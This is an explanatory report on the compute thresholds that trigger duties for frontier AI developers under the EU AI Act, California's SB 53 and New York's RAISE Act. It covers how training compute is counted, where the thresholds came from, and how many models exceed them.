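# Compute thresholds for registering frontier AI training runs

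## What is a compute threshold, and what happens when a model crosses it?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set by law or regulation, above which the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties. It is measured in the arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Each law requires developers above the threshold to do some combination of notifying an authority about the model, testing it, publishing safety documents and reporting serious incidents. Developers do not need permission to cross the threshold in any of these places.

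Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as an initial filter because developers can estimate it before training begins, it is easy to calculate, and it broadly rises with a model's capabilities. They also call it a crude proxy for risk. They think it should identify the models that need further evaluation, and that the results of that evaluation should generally determine which safeguards the developer needs.

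### Training, and the unit in which laws count it

These models consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, called the architecture. Training repeatedly exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters a little each time, so its output gradually improves. Most of a language model's training data is used in pre-training, a long run in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour behind outputs that score well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits the reinforcement-learning stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

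Answering users' questions with a finished model takes further computation, called inference, and a model that reasons at length before it answers can use a great deal of it. The thresholds apply to training, so inference used to answer users does not count toward them. Post-training does count in California and New York.

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP counts the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so it would take about 530,000 of them to reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. Because the threshold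 is a total, a small cluster also crosses it if it runs for long enough.

### How much computing 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are

The Nvidia H100, a later chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a large cluster never reach their peak for long, since they spend time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% of the peak is a reasonable working assumption. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s the sum is then:

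100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s

At that rate the cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP after about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. It passes 10^25 in about three.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, estimated training costs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed a price of $2 per H100 per hour and the same 40% efficiency, then added 50% for bugs and cluster failures. This gave roughly $10 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26, at March 2024 prices. He also assumed 8-bit arithmetic, in which the H100 runs twice as fast as in the calculation above. At the 16-bit speed, his method gives about $21 million and $210 million. All of these figures cover only chip time for one run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments.

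A tenfold difference in a compute threshold greatly changes who falls under a law. By June 2025, a dozen developers had made public 33 models that reached the European threshold, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI. Rijo (2026) reports this count in *Explaining frontier model* and adds that far fewer models exceed 10^26 operations. In 2024, Clark predicted that the European threshold would cover more companies than its drafters expected.

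### Where the thresholds came from

The idea of special rules for the most capable models moved into policy in the summer of 2023. On July 6, Markus Anderljung and co-authors posted "Frontier AI Regulation", a paper on foundation models (large models that suit many tasks) whose capabilities might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Six days later, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a paper by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023). *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* argued that policymakers knew only what companies had chosen to disclose, and proposed that developers file basic facts about their largest models with the government, in confidence. It gave no number of operations, but suggested a threshold near and slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

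In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, set its threshold at 10^25. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but California and New York have since adopted its 10^26 threshold, California in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York in its RAISE Act. Tam reports in *United States* that federal bills requiring audits and evaluations before release have not yet passed.

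### The duties a threshold can trigger

Notification is the least demanding requirement for a developer, who must tell an authority that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. Providers in the EU have two weeks to do so once they cross 10^25 FLOP. The American executive order covered development that was under way or planned.

Under registration, the authority keeps a standing record, and the developer must keep its entry up to date. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), for example, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change, and the state publishes a list of those who have filed.

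A large developer in New York must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). It must publish a transparency report on each model before release. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, partly because it holds companies to their commitments. The weakness of this approach is that the company writes the commitments and also reports on whether it kept them.

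An outside audit addresses the second half of that worry. Illinois has gone further than any other state on audits. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and according to Tam, annual independent audits of compliance begin in 2028.

Licensing would differ from registration because the authority would have to approve a model or a developer beforehand and could refuse. The EU, California and New York do not require licences. To register, a developer only has to file complete and truthful information, not persuade an official that the model is acceptable. Registration can still be a condition of operating. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, and New York forbids operation without a filing. The penalties also differ in severity. New York's specific fine for a missing or false disclosure is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which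 is less than a thousandth of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under the Act. Unpaid assessments and other penalties can be added to the fine.

The EU does not require a licence either, but it demands much more than paperwork. Above 10^25 FLOP, a provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks (essentially, risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

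### Registering a developer, a model or a training run

Laws and proposals use "registration" for records of different things. New York registers the developer, whose disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. Section 1428 itself does not require the developer to list its models or report their training compute, although the state office may ask for more information.

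The Carnegie proposal concerned models' size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Hadfield returned to the idea the following year in *AI Model Registries* (2024), written with McKernon, Glasser and others. It proposed a central national database to which developers would report each qualifying model before deploying it publicly.

A register of training runs would record each run earlier, when the developer plans or begins it. The closest precedent is the reporting of planned and ongoing development under the 2023 executive order.

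What an official can see depends on whether a register lists companies, deployed models or training runs. Suppose a company trains three models above the threshold in one year, keeps two for its own use and releases the third. New York's public list would show one company. A register that developers fill in before public deployment would show one model, and a register of runs would show all three, each from the day its training began. New York partly makes up for not listing the two unreleased models by requiring large developers to send the state a summary, every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) describes.

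### The law in December 2026

Legal duties can apply well before a training run reaches the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who has begun training one and intends to use that many.

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue starts a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in New York in early 2027, on the cluster of 100,000 H100s described above, for a model it will also sell in Europe. New York requires the company to have filed its disclosure statement by then. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day, and the company must notify the European Commission by about day 17. The run passes 10^26 FLOP after 29 days, but the company's status in New York stays the same because it has been a frontier developer there since the run began. Training ends after two months. The company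 publishes its transparency report before or at release, and from then on it must report any critical safety incident within 72 hours.

A smaller company with the same model would have fewer duties. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists the basic transparency report and incident reporting as duties of every frontier developer, while registration and the public framework apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. With runs costing more than $100 million, few companies will cross the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, though a well-funded start-up could.

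The table gives the European and state thresholds. South Korea's AI Basic Act also attaches safety duties to a compute threshold. New York's threshold takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. In the EU, providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) is the source for the general-purpose model duties in the first row, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* for the California date.

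| Law | Training compute | Applies from | Main duties | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates text, images or video (Commission guidelines) | August 2025 | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | Rijo; Legal 500 |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Notification within two weeks, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Heim and Koessler; Rijo; Legal 500 |
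| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | January 2026 | For developers with revenue above $500 million: published safety framework; reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Rijo; The Paypers |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | January 1, 2027 | For all frontier developers: transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. With revenue above $500 million, also registration and a published safety framework | New York State Senate; National Law Review |

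## How is training compute counted?

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips used and how long they ran. With either method, most models are clearly above or below a threshold. For models near a threshold, the result can depend on which activities the developer includes, and European and Californian law differ on which ones to include.

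### Counting from the model's design

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies nearly every parameter by a number from the previous layer of the model, then adds the result to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills in its database of models, counts a multiplication and its addition as two FLOP, as manufacturers usually do when they rate their chips. The forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction, therefore takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

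Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. Each layer needs two calculations here, both about as large as the one in the forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that training can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the same procedure can continue in the layer before it. That makes 4 FLOP per parameter, and 6 with the forward pass. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens:

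C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to several unnamed models. One trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as 10 trillion tokens because each repetition takes as much compute as the first pass. Another has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP used to train a model six times its size on 3.3 trillion tokens.

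Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one.

The formula leaves out most of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same passage. That compute grows with the length of the passage. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper that the Commission cites for the formula, the omission is small if the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it) is well above a twelfth of the passage length. With a width of 16,000 and passages of 8,000 tokens, the omitted compute is about 4% of the compute counted. With passages of 128,000 tokens it is about two-thirds, so a developer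 that trains heavily on long documents needs to include it. In its footnote on this point, the Commission compares a twelfth of the passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically every language model would pass that test.

### Why only active parameters count

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in either pass, so they add nothing to the count. For these models, P in the formula must therefore be the number of active parameters, which are those used for any given token.

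DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, which is six times the European threshold instead of a third of it. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the American AI safety institute MIRI, supports the lower figure. It puts DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further, at about 4 × 10^24.

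Under the European guidelines, developers of neural networks generally multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which excludes idle experts. The European Commission also offers a short formula in which P is the total number of parameters, but only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. A careless reader could overcount by applying it to a mixture-of-experts model. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, was clearer in its earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), where a footnote specified that "parameters" meant those active in each forward pass.

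### Counting from the chips

The sum for the cluster of 100,000 H100s used the hardware method, which multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips reached on average. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

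DeepSeek published enough about V3 to compare the methods. Pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours (9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds) on the H800, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed in the formats used here. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip. The table shows this speed as a share of the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks (the utilisation), and the total an outsider would calculate by assuming 40% or 50% utilisation instead.

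| Format assumed for peak speed | Peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Implied utilisation | Total at 40% | Total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 35% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 17% | 7.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit, so an outsider might reasonably use the 8-bit peak in the second row. Combined with an assumed utilisation of 50%, that peak would give almost three times the count from the model's design, just short of the European threshold. The same run used 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a large 16-bit run, and 17% of the 8-bit peak, which would look poor. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information, because hardware estimates typically require assumptions like these.

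A developer can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, but measurements from the chips' activity logs can include computation that the Commission does not require developers to count. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer that relied on the logs could overstate its training compute by as much as a third.

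Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the total from the 6PD formula by what the chips could have done at full speed. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula is circular, because it returns the 6PD total. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) recommends that providers report both estimates so that a regulator can look for inconsistencies. This helps only if providers measure utilisation independently of the 6PD formula.

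### What the European Commission counts

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that counts compute differently should expect to defend its choice.

The European Commission uses a narrower count for the lower of its two thresholds. To decide whether a model exceeds 10^23 FLOP and is likely to be a general-purpose model, a provider adds up only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. The 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk uses cumulative compute. According to the AI Act's preamble, this covers activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission's guidelines turn this into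 a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, including compute used for reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated for use in training. The compute used to generate it counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold if the data is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, since it needed them all to find those 10. Generating data this way can take more compute than training on the data that is kept. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter, but a developer that keeps one token in ten uses 20 FLOP per parameter for each token it keeps, compared with 6 to train a model of the same size on that token.

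Providers should estimate training compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they already have to plan and reserve computing capacity by then. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks from that point to notify the Commission, even if the run has not begun. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life. The Commission treats a model as the same model after any later changes by its provider, so one released at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would pass the threshold if its provider used another 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning over the following year. The guidelines clearly expect monitoring to continue after release, though a provider might object that the preamble mentions only activities before deployment.

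Providers must document their method and assumptions, and their estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A reported total of 9.0 × 10^24 therefore allows for a true total between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, and the upper part of that range is over the threshold. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast made before training but harder to justify for a finished run, when the developer knows how many tokens it processed and how many hours its chips ran.

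### California's shorter list

SB 53 counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. As in New York, it also counts computing that the developer intends to use. The statute does not mention synthetic data and sets no margin of error. The table compares it with the guidelines.

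| Activity | EU, toward 10^25 | California, toward 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model's capabilities and safety | Need not count | Not mentioned |
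| Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score answers (a reward model) | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model for the new one to imitate | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data and 2.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. In the EU, the model exceeds the threshold whether or not the synthetic data is counted, because pre-training alone is seven times the threshold. In California, it is a frontier model only if the synthetic data is counted, because the total without it is 9.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

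The statute can be read to include or exclude the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Its list begins with "include", which usually means the list is not complete, and the developer generated this data only for training. But the threshold refers to the computing used to train a model, and running a model to produce text is not training in the ordinary sense. The legislature also did not name synthetic data, although the EU had done so a year earlier. A cautious developer would count this compute, since complying costs little compared with a run this size.

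Oddly, the narrower reading could also make the total depend on how the developer uses the model's output. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts that the developer then scores. Generating them can take a large part of the compute, and California appears to count it because the law names reinforcement learning. If the developer instead saved the best attempts and used them for fine-tuning a month later, the same compute would be synthetic data generation and could be left out of the total.

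Even a developer that knows exactly what to include may not know whether its training run crosses the threshold. With the EU's tolerance of 30%, a reported 1.05 × 10^26 could mean actual compute of anywhere from about 7.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. The compute for the disputed synthetic data is only a third of that margin in either direction.

### When one company modifies another's model

Developers often modify a model that somebody else trained. The European Commission regards the modifying company as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test is relative because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one, so even minor changes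 to large models would exceed a fixed threshold.

For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. By Clark's method, that much compute would cost roughly $27 million in chip time at 16-bit speed. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet this threshold. A company whose modification does meet it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carried systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes the new one does too, and the company takes on the full set of duties for such models.

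If a company that modifies a model doesn't know how much compute went into the original and can't estimate it, the test is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about a quarter of the figure that would apply if the original compute were known. Companies that build on large models therefore have a reason to want their suppliers to publish compute figures.

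The rule leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so the second company does not become a provider under the test. The first company never crossed the threshold, and work that others do on their own account is not part of its model. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines also do not explain whether modifications by different companies are added together. The Commission can still designate such a model individually if it learns that the model exists.

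The AI Office's draft would have applied a one-third test to original developers as well, so a large enough update would have created a distinct model. The final text instead counts all of a provider's later work in one running total. California has no numerical test for modifications. Its wording could mean that a company making a "material" change to another developer's 10^26 model inherits the whole count, or that only a developer's own computing counts. The first reading would cover companies that spent very little on training, although most would have less than the $500 million in revenue that triggers the heavier duties.

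### Cases that remain unsettled

Erben and colleagues observe that there is no standard method for measuring compute across different designs and ways of training. They would count everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model unless a specific exception applies. They also warn that any definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose. The guidelines cover the simplest versions of the following cases, but not all the forms they take in practice.

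**Discarded runs.** Before the final run, companies spend compute on experiments at various scales and on models they never release, according to Denain and Wu's analysis for Epoch AI. The Commission does not count compute for work that contributed only through lessons for the researchers. If a developer starts another run from the weights of an abandoned one, the compute used to produce those weights counts. The rule is less clear when a developer trains five complete models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and releases the best. The four rejected models look like experiments, which would leave the total at 9 × 10^24. But when a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. The developer likewise chose the released model by comparing it with the other four, so by that logic the total is 4.5 × 10^25.

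In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists this among the uses of compute that affect performance but that existing measures miss. The European guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher, even if the same company owns both models. The compute used to run the teacher seems to count under the general rule, since it contributes to the student's capabilities. But the specific rule on synthetic data covers it clearly only if the teacher writes new text, not if it merely supplies predictions for existing text. For example, training a student with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Running a teacher with 400 billion parameters on the same tokens takes another 8 × 10^24, and counting it would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, over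 the threshold.

**Merged models.** Developers can merge two or more models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. The Commission therefore adds up the training compute of the original models. These models usually share a base model, and the guidelines do not state explicitly whether to count it once or twice. If two models share a base trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and each received a further 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the merged model's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP when the base counts once and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP when it counts twice. Counting it once is more sensible, because the developer trained the base only once and the model learned from that data only once.

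The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers leaves the count calculated from the model's design unchanged, but it can halve the time the run takes. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days with 16-bit numbers and about 15 days with 8-bit numbers. One could argue for giving lower-precision operations less weight, since each handles less information, but a developer could then halve its declared total by changing the number format, even if the resulting model were about as capable. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so a literal reader could exclude integer arithmetic. California, following the 2023 executive order, counts "integer or floating-point operations".

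## Why were 10^25 and 10^26 chosen?

Neither the European Union nor the Biden administration published a calculation behind its threshold. Drafts, earlier proposals and officials' remarks show fairly clearly that the European threshold was meant to include the most capable models of 2023, and the American one to sit above them. The drafters' reasons for choosing these exact figures largely have to be inferred.

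### How the EU arrived at 10^25

Compute came up late in the negotiations on the AI Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models of every size. That autumn Spain, which then chaired the member governments in the Council of the EU, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models only. In November, Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported that France, Germany and several other governments opposed the idea. Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, responded with four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

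*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the negotiators debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite press coverage from November 2023 as a sign that an earlier draft may have used an even higher figure. The figure of 10^25 appears in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dated December 6, 2023, two days before the political agreement. The proposal doesn't explain the number, but it specifies that the threshold should detect any model at least as capable as the most advanced ones on record.

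In December 2023, the obvious example of such a model was GPT-4. OpenAI has never disclosed its training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the negotiators wanted a power of ten that included GPT-4, 10^25 was the highest available. A threshold of 10^24 would also have covered Google's PaLM from 2022, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

This reconstruction fits the numbers, but the officials' account supports only part of it. After the deal, they said the threshold was meant to capture the current frontier models, but that lawmakers had not discussed whether it covered GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements come from Techcom's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch report. The drafters could still have known the public estimates without raising them in the final talks. The European Commission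 later explained that the threshold is a way to capture the most advanced models, and that training one costs tens of millions of euros.

Industry had objected to numerical thresholds during the negotiations. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned that, in such a young field, the proposed thresholds might not be the best proxies for risk. *Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024), from the French AI association Hub France IA, argued that a fixed number would need constant updating and would be easy to get around. The compromise text addresses the complaint about updating by letting the Commission amend the threshold.

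### How the United States arrived at 10^26

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, five weeks before the European compromise. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Its own numbers, including 10^26, applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions.

The 10^26 figure was already under discussion in Washington. In April 2023, Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that developers report training runs above 10^27 operations. His colleague Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26 in Senate testimony later that year. "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and co-authors, also gave 10^26 as an example of a simple threshold for potentially dangerous models. The drafters probably took the figure from this discussion, but the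 only evidence is the timing and the matching number.

The 10^26 threshold was roughly five times the estimated compute of GPT-4 and excluded every model then known. Heim and Koessler read the order as designed to capture future models. A government that considers existing models tolerable, but does not know what the next generation will be able to do, has good reason to set a threshold above existing models. It can then learn about new models early without requiring anything of the developers of old ones.

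### The two thresholds of 10^23

The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences, probably because specialised biology models are small. Heim and Koessler write that AI tools for particular biological tasks generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them all. That ratio would imply a threshold of 10^24, but the order's was ten times lower. By July 2024, one model was estimated to have exceeded the biological threshold.

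Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for biological models. Researchers have little evidence on how the abilities of these models grow with compute, and data quality matters much more than it does for general-purpose models. By Clark's method, reaching the threshold of 10^23 operations costs about $100,000 to $210,000 in chip time, which many university laboratories can afford. Pistillo and colleagues add that officials may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

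The EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, has a different history. The December 2023 compromise suggested that models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data could count as general. The Commission later turned this into a compute figure, first proposing 10^22 and then raising it to 10^23, as Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model with about a billion parameters and a substantial dataset would typically reach the final figure. This seems less likely under the 6PD formula, because a model with a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reaching 10^22 would take only 1.7 trillion.

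### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Its original definition of a covered model used the federal figure of 10^26 operations. In the version that the legislature passed, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

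A model had to meet both conditions, so the cost test could only remove models from the bill's scope. It removed few when the bill passed. In March 2024, Clark estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $104 million, just above the bill's $100 million threshold, or double that with 16-bit arithmetic. As computing became cheaper, the cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold. For example, if chip prices fell by half, a run of 10^26 operations that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and no longer be covered. A developer would then need 1.33 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million.

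The bill's definition does not state a reason for the two conditions, but together they appear intended to keep start-ups and universities outside the law permanently, however cheap large training runs became. The drawback was that a developer with unusually cheap computing could have trained a very capable model without being covered, even though paying less for chips does not make a model safer.

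The main cost test would start to exclude models once a dollar bought more than 10^18 operations, roughly the price in Clark's estimate. The cost test for fine-tuning was looser and would start to exclude models only once a dollar bought more than 3 × 10^18.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. When California adopted SB 53 a year later, the legislature kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test. To protect small companies, it reserved the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A revenue test does not depend on chip prices, but it can give two companies with identical models different duties.

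### How many models are above each threshold

When the AI Act's negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, four of the models now on Epoch AI's list for the 10^25 FLOP threshold had been released or announced: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2, which was right at the threshold. No known model exceeded 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed his order, or for more than a year afterward. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to exceed it was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. The order's threshold therefore never applied to a released model publicly known to exceed it, although xAI would have had to report its training run while the order was in force.

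Epoch AI's latest list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and gives compute estimates for 25 of them. The table shows how many of these 25 would remain at higher thresholds, and how many developers made them.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models with an estimate at or above it | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | 12 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 |

The two models above 10^26 are Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true total is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The eight models without an estimate all come from OpenAI and Google, and some of them could also be above 10^26.

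These counts are too low for the end of 2026 because the list as of November 24, 2026 contained no model released after mid-2025. Even for the period the list covers, the counts exclude 22 models that Epoch AI thought were probably below 10^25 but might have been above it. The list includes only models that developers have announced, and it does not count versions of the same base model separately.

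Closed models are the main source of error. If a developer publishes too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method puts both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25, so they could easily be below the European threshold. It does not work for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also reflect the extra computing they use when answering.

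### Choosing a threshold on principle

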